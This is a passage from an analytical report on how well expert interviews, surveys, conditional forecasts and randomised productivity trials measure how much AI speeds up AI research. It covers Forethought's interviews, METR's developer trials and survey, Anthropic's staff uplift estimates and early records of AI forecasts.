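Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews from March 2024 with five researchers who worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company in which 30 AI copies replace each employee. Every copy has that employee's skills and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times its former cognitive labour. It also gets enough extra compute to run the copies, while compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate. The researchers estimated how long one of their own past projects would have taken at such a company, and how quickly the company would make the progress that normally takes several years or decades.

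Forethought sums up the answers as a pace of 2 to 20 times the normal one. If labour raises the pace through a power law, L^a, as in the minimal model, each speed-up implies an elasticity:

a = log(speed-up) / log(900)

A twofold speed-up gives 0.10 and a twentyfold one gives 0.44. In the earlier example with a + b = β = 0.5, the loop would sustain itself once φ passes about 5 at the low end of this range, but only about 1.1 at the high end. The individual answers spread a little wider than the summary:

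| Researcher | Normal progress and the time it would take | Speed-up | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 10 years in 4 to 5 | 2 to 2.5 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| 1 | 30 years in 10 | 3 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 | 10 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 10 years in 3 to 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 | 3 | 0.16 |
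| 5 | 10 years in 1 to 2 | 5 to 10 | 0.24 to 0.34 |

The speed-up should depend on the length of the period, even if a is constant. Ten years of normal progress include ten years of growth in compute and staff, and a company that makes the same progress in four years has had only four years of that growth. If a = 0.4, b = 0.1 and both inputs grow threefold a year, a company with 900 times the labour makes three years' worth of gains in software efficiency in about five months, a sevenfold speed-up. Ten years' worth takes it about five years, a twofold speed-up.

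Researcher 4's answers roughly follow this pattern, but those of Researchers 1 and 5 show the opposite. These two may have been thinking of better AI systems joining the research later, or of a new paradigm, which one interviewee expected within 3 to 10 years. Researcher 3's answer doesn't fit the model if inputs would otherwise have kept tripling, because the growth from 57 years of tripling far exceeds a one-off factor of 900. The 0.44 at the top of the range therefore comes from an answer that the conversion model can't produce. The three-year answers are the safest to convert, but even they give estimates that are too low. In the example, a true value of 0.4 would appear as 0.28.

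A hard compute bottleneck would also make the conversion misleading. Suppose the first tenfold rise in labour makes research four times as fast, but more labour adds nothing because promising experiments already occupy every chip. A researcher who understood this would answer "four times" for the 900-fold scenario. The formula would convert that to an elasticity of 0.20, although the elasticity is actually 0.60 up to tenfold labour and zero beyond it.

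| Labour | Actual pace | Pace predicted with a = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| × 3 | × 1.9 | × 1.25 |
| × 10 | × 4 | × 1.6 |
| × 900 | × 4 | × 4 |
| × 1,000,000 | × 4 | × 17 |

The fitted figure is much too low for the modest gains in labour that AI might supply at first, and much too high for a takeoff with millions of AI researchers. One interviewee said experiments already wait in a queue for compute, which suggests something like this bottleneck. Asking about 2, 10 and 100 times the labour as well would have shown whether the curve flattens.

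The factor of 900 also combines two changes that might have different effects. Thirty copies can pursue different ideas at once, but they have to coordinate. One interviewee worried that they would create work for each other, like engineers who must review one another's code. Thinking 30 times as fast avoids that problem, but waiting for a one-day experiment then becomes equivalent to waiting a month.

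Forethought's interviewees also estimated the separate gains from bug-free experiments, better experiment design, smaller experiments and better allocation of resources. Researcher 5's four estimates multiply to about 1.5x, but they expected overall progress to be 3 to 10 times as fast. Researcher 3's multiply to at least 400x, but their overall estimate was 20x. The separate and overall estimates can be consistent, because the gains overlap, most apply only to the experimental part of a project, and faster coding isn't among them. But a modeller who multiplied the separate gains to get the total would calculate an elasticity of 0.88 for Researcher 3, twice the figure in the table.

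### Compute as a bottleneck

Most of the five interviewees named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. But the interviewers had just told them that labour would be abundant and that experiment compute would grow no faster than before, so when asked which bottlenecks remained, they had few others to name.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers more open questions in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. None of the 14 core questions mentions compute, so this is better evidence than the near-unanimity among Forethought's five. The other 14 researchers may well have agreed that compute is a limit without bringing it up.

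"Compute" can also refer to several links in a model, so two people who both call compute the bottleneck can need different equations to describe it. A company needs compute for experiments (K in the minimal model), for training the final system (C), and for running the AI systems that do the research (which limits L). Some of Field's interviewees also pointed out that chips serving customers can't do research at the same time. A shortage of experiment compute makes extra labour less useful, whereas a shortage of compute for running AI researchers limits how much extra labour there is. Forethought's scenario assumes that the second shortage doesn't occur.

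Researchers also disagree about whether small experiments can replace large ones, although their knowledge should settle the question. The answer determines which of the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily labour replaces compute is right. Forethought's interviewees said that small experiments are already standard practice and that coding time accounts for most of their cost, so abundant labour would allow many more of them. But one warned that some methods work only at scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, might not improve GPT-2 although it works on GPT-4. Asked how much faster experiments would go if AI moved them to smaller scales wherever possible, one researcher said 5% and another said tenfold.

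An earlier and much larger survey seems to contradict the interviews. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of American AI researchers that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran mainly in June 2022. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from a list of about 31,000 people. 90% said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

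Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in universities, and few worked at close to the scale of a frontier AI company. The researchers who used the most compute worried most about having enough, more often changed their plans because they lacked it, and were more likely to see it as a driver of progress. Industry and academic researchers hardly differed in this respect. Using a lot of compute may cause this concern, or people who already think compute matters may choose projects that need a lot of it. Either way, a model of frontier companies should give most weight to the heaviest users' answers, but the survey included too few of them for firm conclusions. CSET concluded only that compute isn't an all-purpose lever for AI research.

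Even a perfect survey of spending priorities wouldn't reveal the elasticities. The return on the next dollar spent on an input is proportional to the input's elasticity divided by current spending on it. Suppose a group spends $100,000 on staff and $1 million on compute, with elasticities of 0.1 for labour and 0.4 for compute. Its next dollar would return 2.5 times as much if spent on staff, even though compute has four times the elasticity. A group that answers "talent first" may therefore just be short of people relative to its compute.

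Gelles and colleagues also asked what drives progress across the whole field. For the past decade, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven it, and 31% strongly agreed that better algorithms had. For the next decade, the figures were 40% for compute and 53% for algorithms. These answers are difficult to use in a model because better algorithms are partly a product of compute. In the minimal model, A grows because researchers run experiments, so someone who credits algorithms might be indirectly crediting experiment compute.

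A question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) comes closer to an elasticity. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed people who had recently published at two major machine-learning conferences. According to Gelles and colleagues, the question was how different amounts of researchers, data, compute, funding or algorithmic progress in the past would have changed today's AI capabilities. AI Impacts had not yet published the full results when Gelles and colleagues wrote. Cunningham's group wants to ask research managers almost the same question, except that AI Impacts' version is about the past.

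An answer to this question can describe either the pace of research or the total progress made. Suppose that a = 0.4 and β = 0.5, and that software efficiency doubled ten times over a decade. With half as many researchers throughout, research would have gone 24% more slowly at any given level of efficiency. But slower progress would also have left more easy ideas to find, so by the end of the decade the field would have lost only about 0.8 of its ten doublings, or 8%. Respondents who agree exactly about a and β could therefore answer 24% or 8%, depending on which quantity they have in mind. A modeller who read the 8% as a loss of pace would infer an elasticity of 0.12 instead of 0.4.

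More respondents wouldn't remove this ambiguity. AI Impacts received 2,778 responses to its 2023 survey, a response rate of 15%. That many responses makes the random error in a median small, but if respondents read the question in different ways, the median still wouldn't correspond to any single parameter.

In a 2019 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, cited by Gelles and colleagues, a majority of the experts surveyed thought that unlimited compute would speed up AI progress by 50% or more. Under the formula L^a × K^b, unlimited compute would bring unlimited speed, so anyone who gives a finite figure believes that something else eventually becomes the limit. That supports a formula in which labour and compute are complements. The survey had no matching question about unlimited talent, so it can't show whether adding talent alone would run into an equal limit.

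### Engineering, ideas and research taste

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) comes closest to studying the link from AI capability to research labour. For Epoch AI, Owen interviewed eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities. They described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but fairly quick, and coding and debugging as equally important but slow. All eight expected engineering to be the main driver of automation over the following five years, but they disagreed about the pace. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions within that time, two expected only modest help, and four fell in between. One of the pessimists called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

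Owen showed the eight participants sample tasks from evaluations then under development, such as replacing one component of a language model and testing the result. Six of them thought that an AI able to do such tasks on its own would automate a substantial share of their hours, and some of their descriptions suggested about half. If AI takes over half of a researcher's hours and the researcher can fill the freed time with the remaining kinds of work, output doubles. At 60%, one participant's figure, output is 2.5 times as high. These multiples are values of u, the uplift to labour, and don't directly measure the pace of progress, because the extra experiments still need compute.

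Owen's participants were probably better at judging the order of automation than its timing. Six of them doubted that AI would soon manage the sample tasks. Two years later, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) described an agent setup by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that changes code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change, and repeats.

Fifteen of the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed also distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two said more specifically that AI can produce plenty of ideas, but someone has to tell the good ones from the bad. This supports treating coding labour and research taste as separate variables with separate curves, as the AI Futures Model does.

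The value of better taste is much less certain. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that near-optimal experiment design wouldn't be much better than what competent researchers already do, partly because noisy results limit how well anyone can choose experiments. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so an AI that picked more of those would make a large difference. In the AI Futures Model, the first view implies a low multiplier for top researchers and the second implies a high one. Neither interviewee gave a number for how quickly AI's taste improves.

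### Conditional forecasts as a measure of link strength

A forecaster can also estimate a link without naming a parameter, by giving both the unconditional probability of an outcome and its probability if some earlier event has happened. METR tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, in a pilot published in August 2025 with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters.

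The outcome was that effective compute would grow three times as fast, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029 it would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018. The condition was that evaluations show AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects.

| Group | Median probability | Median given the month-long milestone |
|---|---|---|
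| 8 experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| 10 superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

The gap between superforecasters and experts shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR infers that reaching the milestone would resolve most of their disagreement about acceleration. On this reading, superforecasters doubt that AI will soon do month-long research, but largely agree with experts about what would follow if it did. The odds implied by the superforecasters' median changed by a factor of about 2.5, while those implied by the experts' median hardly changed.

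The small shift among experts doesn't show that they think the link is weak. If T is the acceleration and E is the milestone, a consistent forecaster must satisfy

P(T) = P(E) × P(T given E) + (1 − P(E)) × P(T without E)

Imagine one expert whose two answers equal the medians, 20% and 20.5%. The strength of the link then depends on how likely this expert thought the milestone was to begin with:

| P(E) | P(T given E) | P(T without E) |
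|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.5% | 19.5% |
| 90% | 20.5% | 15.5% |
| 97% | 20.5% | 3.8% |

In the first row, the milestone makes almost no difference to the probability of acceleration. In the last row, it makes acceleration five times as likely, but the expert was already nearly sure the milestone would happen, so learning that it had would change their forecast little. Neither group found another condition, a superhuman score on the day-long tasks of the RE-Bench benchmark, very informative. METR explains this in the same way, since many participants already expected AI to reach that score by 2027. To measure how strongly a milestone is linked to acceleration, a survey also needs the probability of acceleration without the milestone.

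Medians make the problem worse because they needn't satisfy the equation. If three forecasters raise their estimates from 5%, 20% and 40% to 15%, 20.5% and 80%, the median rises by only half a percentage point, although two of the three at least doubled their estimates. With only eight experts, a 93% confidence interval for the median runs from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest, assuming a random sample. METR says that its sample doesn't represent AI experts generally and that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

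A conditional forecast also mixes cause with correlation. If AI does month-long research by 2027, companies have probably bought more chips and found better algorithms than expected, which would speed up progress anyway. A causal model needs the effect of the milestone with everything else unchanged, which is likely to be smaller than the shift in the forecast. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to accelerate. This makes chip purchases a less likely explanation for the shift, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, such as better algorithms.

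Participants may also have imagined different events. Most of the experts took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split. When the condition was instead that a panel of experts agrees AI can replace human researchers, the experts put the acceleration above 50%, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The groups' disagreement about this stronger milestone suggests that their medians for the weaker one converged at 18–20% partly by coincidence.

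The Forecasting Research Institute returned to the feedback from AI to AI research in a larger panel survey in November and December 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panellists' forecasts of benchmark scores, hiring, company valuations and data centre growth. The median expert expected the capacity of the largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030. Anyone can later check these forecasts against the results. But they concern the inputs and outputs of the feedback loop, and a forecaster could get all of them right without having any view on how strongly one affects the other.

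### Laboratories, universities and shared assumptions

Agreement among researchers is stronger evidence when their reasons differ. In Field and colleagues' study, people at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants generally said their colleagues agreed with them. Seven of the 25 participants worked at frontier companies at the time. If the errors of any two of those seven have a correlation of 0.5, averaging all seven opinions is less accurate than averaging two independent ones.

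Field lists three explanations that interviewees gave for the split: people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, people at the companies have seen AI exceed expectations first-hand, and the companies have a financial interest in exaggeration. The first and third are reasons to discount what company researchers say, but the second is a reason to trust them more than outsiders. Academics have biases too. One participant said that anyone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion in academic circles risks looking like a crackpot.

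Former employees offer a partial test of whether experience inside a company is enough to convince people, since they have that experience but no longer depend on the company for a salary. If it were enough, their views should be closer to those of current staff, but the four in this study had mixed views. Four people can't show much, though, and those who leave may have been more doubtful from the start.

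Recruitment adds to the uncertainty. Field's group invited 182 researchers, and 10 of the 25 who took part came through referrals or professional contacts, although the interviewers asked for people who might disagree. Forethought found all five of its interviewees through existing networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Field's interviewers also asked participants whether they had read *AI 2027*, and several participants cited METR's time horizons unprompted. The one forecasting researcher in the sample divided AI research into taste and implementation, as the AI Futures Model does. A forecasting researcher probably knows that model, so the match is hardly an independent check on it.

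Most of these doubts do not undermine the case for including experiment compute. Most of Forethought's interviewees named compute as the main constraint on progress, although they leaned towards fast progress and bias alone would have led them to play down constraints. Heavy compute users in CSET's survey reported the same concern before ChatGPT existed, and without being told about a future with many AI researchers. Because these groups have different biases, their agreement is decent evidence that a model of frontier research needs an input for experiment compute. It doesn't support any particular exponent, since the same five interviewees produced values of a from 0.06 to 0.44.

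Model builders could have used this evidence earlier. Forethought published its interviews in March 2025 and thanked Eli Lifland for his comments. The model behind *AI 2027*, released the following month, still left out experiment compute.

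## Speed-ups from AI tools: reported, forecast and measured

Uplift is easier to check than an elasticity because an experimenter can time people working with and without AI. METR has run two such trials with software developers. It also collected forecasts of the first trial's result, so that trial directly tested judgement about a quantity that models of AI progress use.

### The early-2025 trial

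*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. They worked on well-known open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The tasks were real work, such as bug fixes, and took about two hours each. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

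METR compared how long developers took on tasks they had defined before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished tasks, which AI can increase without more work getting done. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour that a task was forecast to take when they could use AI.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Equivalent speed |
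|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less | 1.25x |
| 34 economists | 39% less | 1.64x |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84x |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so even its favourable end is far from every forecast. The outside experts knew the study's design, the projects and how much experience the developers had with AI, and METR paid them for accuracy. The average forecasts of the economists and the machine-learning experts both missed by almost 60 percentage points, although they were only one point apart and their agreement would have looked like good evidence before the results came in.

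The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, something they had years of practice at. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they used AI and 0.59 when they didn't. They went wrong when comparing how long the same task would take with and without AI, a comparison nobody gets to observe. Model builders who ask researchers how much AI speeds them up are asking them to make this comparison.

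The slowdown may not apply elsewhere. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the size of the code. AI might well have helped the same developers write a small new program, as AI researchers often do. The tools were also much weaker than those of 2026. The gap between the speed-up developers believed they got and the measured effect is more relevant to causal models, though the study covered only 16 developers.

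### The late-2025 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out a whole task on their own. METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks in February 2026. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (a speed of 1.22x), with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time (1.04x), with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The returning developers' interval overlaps slightly with the one from the first trial, so the trials alone don't prove that uplift rose. METR thinks it probably did, mainly because of what participants told it.

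METR considers the new figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, probably in part because pay had been cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Most of the time AI saves can go unmeasured if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves six minutes on each of seven tasks and 90 minutes on each of the other three, a total saving of 26%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the measured saving is 5%.

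For this reason METR regards its estimates as a likely lower bound, though it thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. This trial missed the people and tasks that developers expected AI to help most, but the first trial showed that such expectations can be very wrong. Some developers may also prefer AI because it makes work less tiring, whether or not it makes them faster. The true uplift in late 2025 was probably higher than 1.04x to 1.22x, but the trial doesn't show how much higher.

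Other designs would fix some of these problems but create new ones. If METR assigned everyone the same tasks, developers couldn't withhold any, but the work would be less realistic. If it assigned each developer to use AI on all tasks or none, even more people would refuse to join. Agents also make it difficult to time tasks, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs.

### Speed and value

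Both trials fixed the tasks in advance. In ordinary work, people switch to different tasks when AI makes some tasks quicker, so the question of how much faster they are has several correct answers. METR (2026) illustrates this with a software engineer who writes documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the work is √(documents × pull requests), so the engineer does best by spending half the time on each.

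In an eight-hour day, the engineer produces 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests without AI, or 4 of each with AI:

| Measure of uplift | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on pull requests alone | 5 ÷ 1 | 5x |
| Speed on the new mix of tasks | (4 × 1 + 4 × 5) ÷ 8 | 3x |
| Value produced | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24x |
| Speed on the old mix of tasks | 8 ÷ (4 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) | 1.67x |

The value figure falls between the speeds on the old and new mixes. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) set out this ordering in *Formal Uplift* for a person who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. Speed on the old mix is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made quicker. Speed on the new mix is too high because it is calculated as if the engineer would otherwise have spent 20 hours writing four pull requests by hand, but without AI, most of them would not have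 been written.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the speed-up on that week's tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x. If the website adds little to the research, the uplift in value is close to 1x, which means almost no gain.

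The ordering also requires people to know how much AI helps with each task, which the developers in the early-2025 trial did not. Someone with the same misconception could shift towards tasks where AI only seems to help and end up producing less than before.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median self-reported speed-up from AI was 3x. METR also asked about value in three ways: how long it would have taken to produce last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

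Reported gains in speed should exceed reported gains in value if people have moved towards tasks that are quick to do with AI, and they did, although METR had expected a larger gap. The answers about value were less consistent with one another. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to produce the value of one month's work with it should also say that they would have produced about half as much in one month without it, but the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. METR removed ten respondents for serious anomalies, but only a third of the people who answered had no inconsistency or other warning sign. Most respondents probably had a rough impression of AI's usefulness and turned it into a slightly different number for each question.

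These differences are large enough to change a model's forecast. The gain over working without AI is 0.4 at an uplift of 1.4x and 1.0 at 2x. In Kokotajlo's simple uplift model, with the gain doubling every five months, using 1.4x instead of 2x delays the predicted arrival of Automated Coder by almost seven months.

Agreement with earlier surveys doesn't make this survey's answers accurate. Respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025. METR points out that this matches what the developers in its first trial believed, but those developers were slower with AI. The survey covered different people and more varied work, so 1.3x may be right for them, or they may have overestimated their uplift as the developers in the trial did.

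METR's own employees reported lower value gains than any other subgroup. METR weakly favours the explanation that they know about its trials and have corrected for people's tendency to overestimate. They could also have corrected too far, or do work in which AI helps less. If METR's explanation is right, telling respondents about past errors first would be an easy way to improve a survey. Nobody has measured how much AI helps METR's staff, so the survey results don't show whether they corrected by the right amount or too much.

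METR also examined the seven people who reported an uplift of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It looked at public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others, and thought that a fifth had agents doing a lot of productive work but had gained more in quantity than in value. It had too little information about the remaining two. Because METR picked these cases for being extreme, they cast little doubt on the median, but they would affect an average.

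The sample may be biased too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to finish a long questionnaire.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has published estimates by its staff of how much AI tools increase their productivity. The estimates appear in its system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany new models, and cover people at a leading AI company, a group the trials did not include.

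| Model | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7, of whom 6 gave a figure | 1.15x to about 2x, median 1.25x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | fewer than 20 | median 2x, mean above 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 1.3x to 8x, mean 2.52x |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 130 | geometric mean about 4x |

The AI Futures Project took its doubling time from this rise. The samples are small, and Anthropic summarised them in different ways. In the Opus 4.5 survey, using the mean instead of the median raises the gain from 1 to more than 2.

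The change of statistic matters less for the trend as a whole. The six estimates for Sonnet 4.5 have a geometric mean of 1.35x. If the trend starts from that figure instead of 1.25x, the gain doubles every 2.3 months rather than every 2. A larger survey of Anthropic staff found a self-reported productivity boost of 50%, and starting from 1.5x gives a doubling time of 2.7 months. The change from asking heavy users of AI to running a poll on the messaging service Slack could have a bigger effect.

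The wording is harder to assess. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked technical staff about their productivity uplift compared with having no AI assistance. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that almost no details of the survey are public and that "productivity uplift" could mean several things. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, that AI is worth as much as making the company four times bigger, or that AI is worth as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The last claim is by far the strongest. Redwood Research put the uplift in that last sense at about 1.55x, with low confidence, and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a number closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

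Anthropic has its own reasons to doubt initial judgements of its models' abilities. In a separate survey, 1 of 18 employees thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that this number would fall after follow-up discussions with respondents, as it had for the previous model. It also investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. It found that each contribution was real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind.

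### An estimate from code output

A company's records offer a way to estimate uplift without asking anyone about it. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses this figure to estimate the uplift in what each researcher produces. In the simplest version,

U = M^s

where M is the increase in code output, s is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the uplift. With M = 8 and s = 0.5, U is 2.83x. Output rises much less than eightfold because the other half of the job hasn't become any faster.

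Kwa then drops the assumption that researchers keep spending half their time on coding. If code is of little use without more thinking and planning, they spend less time coding, so producing eight times as much code requires a speed-up of about 23x per hour. That frees much of their time for other work, and U comes to 2.75x. If code can largely replace other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a speed-up of 4.2x per hour is enough, and U is 3.07x. The estimate therefore depends very little on how well code substitutes for other work, which is one of the hardest things to judge.

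The result depends much more on s, ranging from 1.87x at s = 0.3 to 4.29x at s = 0.7. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked considered reasonable, so the result still relies on expert judgement.

AI also writes longer code. Ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84x and 2.08x. His central estimate is about 2.5x, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The calculation assumes that researchers spend their time where it produces the most value. They may instead write more code because coding with AI is fun. In that case, eight times as much code would be worth less than the formula implies.

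### From research labour to progress

Even a correct figure for research labour has to be converted into a speed-up in AI progress. Redwood Research assumes that research output is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so four times the labour with the same compute gives about 2.15 times the output. It also assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from growing training runs, whose growth doesn't speed up when employees work faster. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast.

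Anthropic started from the same 4x uplift and concluded that progress was less than twice as fast. It estimated that doubling the pace would require an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40x. If the pace of progress is proportional to labour raised to some power, this implies an exponent of about 0.19, because 40^0.19 ≈ 2. Under Redwood Research's assumptions, an uplift of 5.3x would be enough to double the pace.

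| Labour uplift | Source | Progress, Redwood Research's assumptions | Progress, Anthropic's implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | Redwood Research's guess | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 2.5x | Kwa's central estimate | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff survey | 1.8x | 1.3x |

The top and bottom rows differ mainly because they interpret 4x differently, and the last two columns differ because they use different values for an elasticity. Better surveys could settle what staff meant by 4x, but not the value of the elasticity. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project inferred, partly by judgement, that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. That estimate fits Redwood Research's assumptions more easily than Anthropic's, because it would require a labour uplift of about 3.7x under Redwood's assumptions and about 17x under Anthropic's exponent.

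### Using self-reports despite their bias

The main argument for using self-reports is that the alternatives are slow and expensive. METR began its second trial in August 2025 and published the results six months later, by which time the tools had changed. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because doing a task without AI takes longer relative to doing it with AI. A company can survey its staff in a few days and can ask about models it hasn't released. For Mythos Preview, Redwood Research considered the staff survey almost the only direct public evidence of acceleration.

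METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and prioritizing managers or people who study productivity over individual staff. Redwood Research would rather have answers from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than from a representative sample. Both proposals should reduce misunderstandings, but they might not have corrected the error in the early-2025 trial, where the question was simple and the forecasters understood it.

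A survey gives the right doubling time for the gain from AI if people always multiply their true gain by the same factor. In METR's first trial, however, developers reported a gain of 0.25 when the true figure was −0.16, and no positive factor turns a loss into a gain. They might instead have overstated their total speed by a constant factor, which would be 1.25 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.5. Dividing the speed-ups in Anthropic's surveys by that factor turns 1.25x into 0.84x and 4x into 2.7x. AI would then have gone from slowing staff down to speeding them up, and the gain would have no doubling time over that period because it started out negative.

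The bias may also have changed as the tools improved. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff report their speed-up on the tasks they now do, including those they would never have done by hand. As agents become able to do more of these tasks, reported speed can rise quickly while value rises slowly, and part of the growth from 1.25x to 4x would then come from growing bias. The bias could also shrink if workers gradually learn where AI wastes their time. METR's respondents expected slower growth than Anthropic's surveys show. Their median was 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027, which implies that the gain over 1x will double in about 20 months.

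To find out whether the bias is stable, researchers would have to measure uplift and ask the same people about it at two or more dates. METR's own early-2025 trial is the only study it knows of that has done both even once. Later measurements would also have to be more precise. The interval in that trial is consistent with developers having overstated their speed by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.7, so another trial of the same size could easily miss a substantial change.

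Timing fixed tasks would still measure only speed. To measure value, a company could withdraw AI from randomly chosen teams for a month and have managers who don't know which teams lost it judge what each team produced. If uplift is close to 4x, each team without AI would lose about three-quarters of a month's output. METR has suggested a similar test for individuals, to find out how much AI tools are worth to them.

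## The track record of forecasts about AI progress

METR's first trial could test people's judgement because it measured what they had forecast. No such measurement exists for most numbers in a causal model, and the closest substitute is how well similar people have forecast questions whose answers are now known. Several groups have graded these forecasts, over horizons from a few weeks to about three years.

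### Early records

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed. If forecasters keep putting the date about twenty years away, their predictions probably don't depend much on evidence about AI. The latest predictions could still turn out to be right, even if they aren't based on such evidence.

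In a long study of political experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that they predicted events less well than crude statistical extrapolations did. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers, cites this result as a reason to doubt its respondents' forecasts, but argues that research is more regular than politics. Although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, computer hardware, genomics and solar energy have all improved at fairly steady rates, and experts could extrapolate such trends.

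The respondents had also expected AI to reach many of the survey's milestones within ten years, so their reliability could be checked against what happened. For example, the median forecast was that AI would be able to write high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT arguably could do this soon after its release in late 2022, but whoever scores the forecast has to decide what mark the essay must get and how original it must be.

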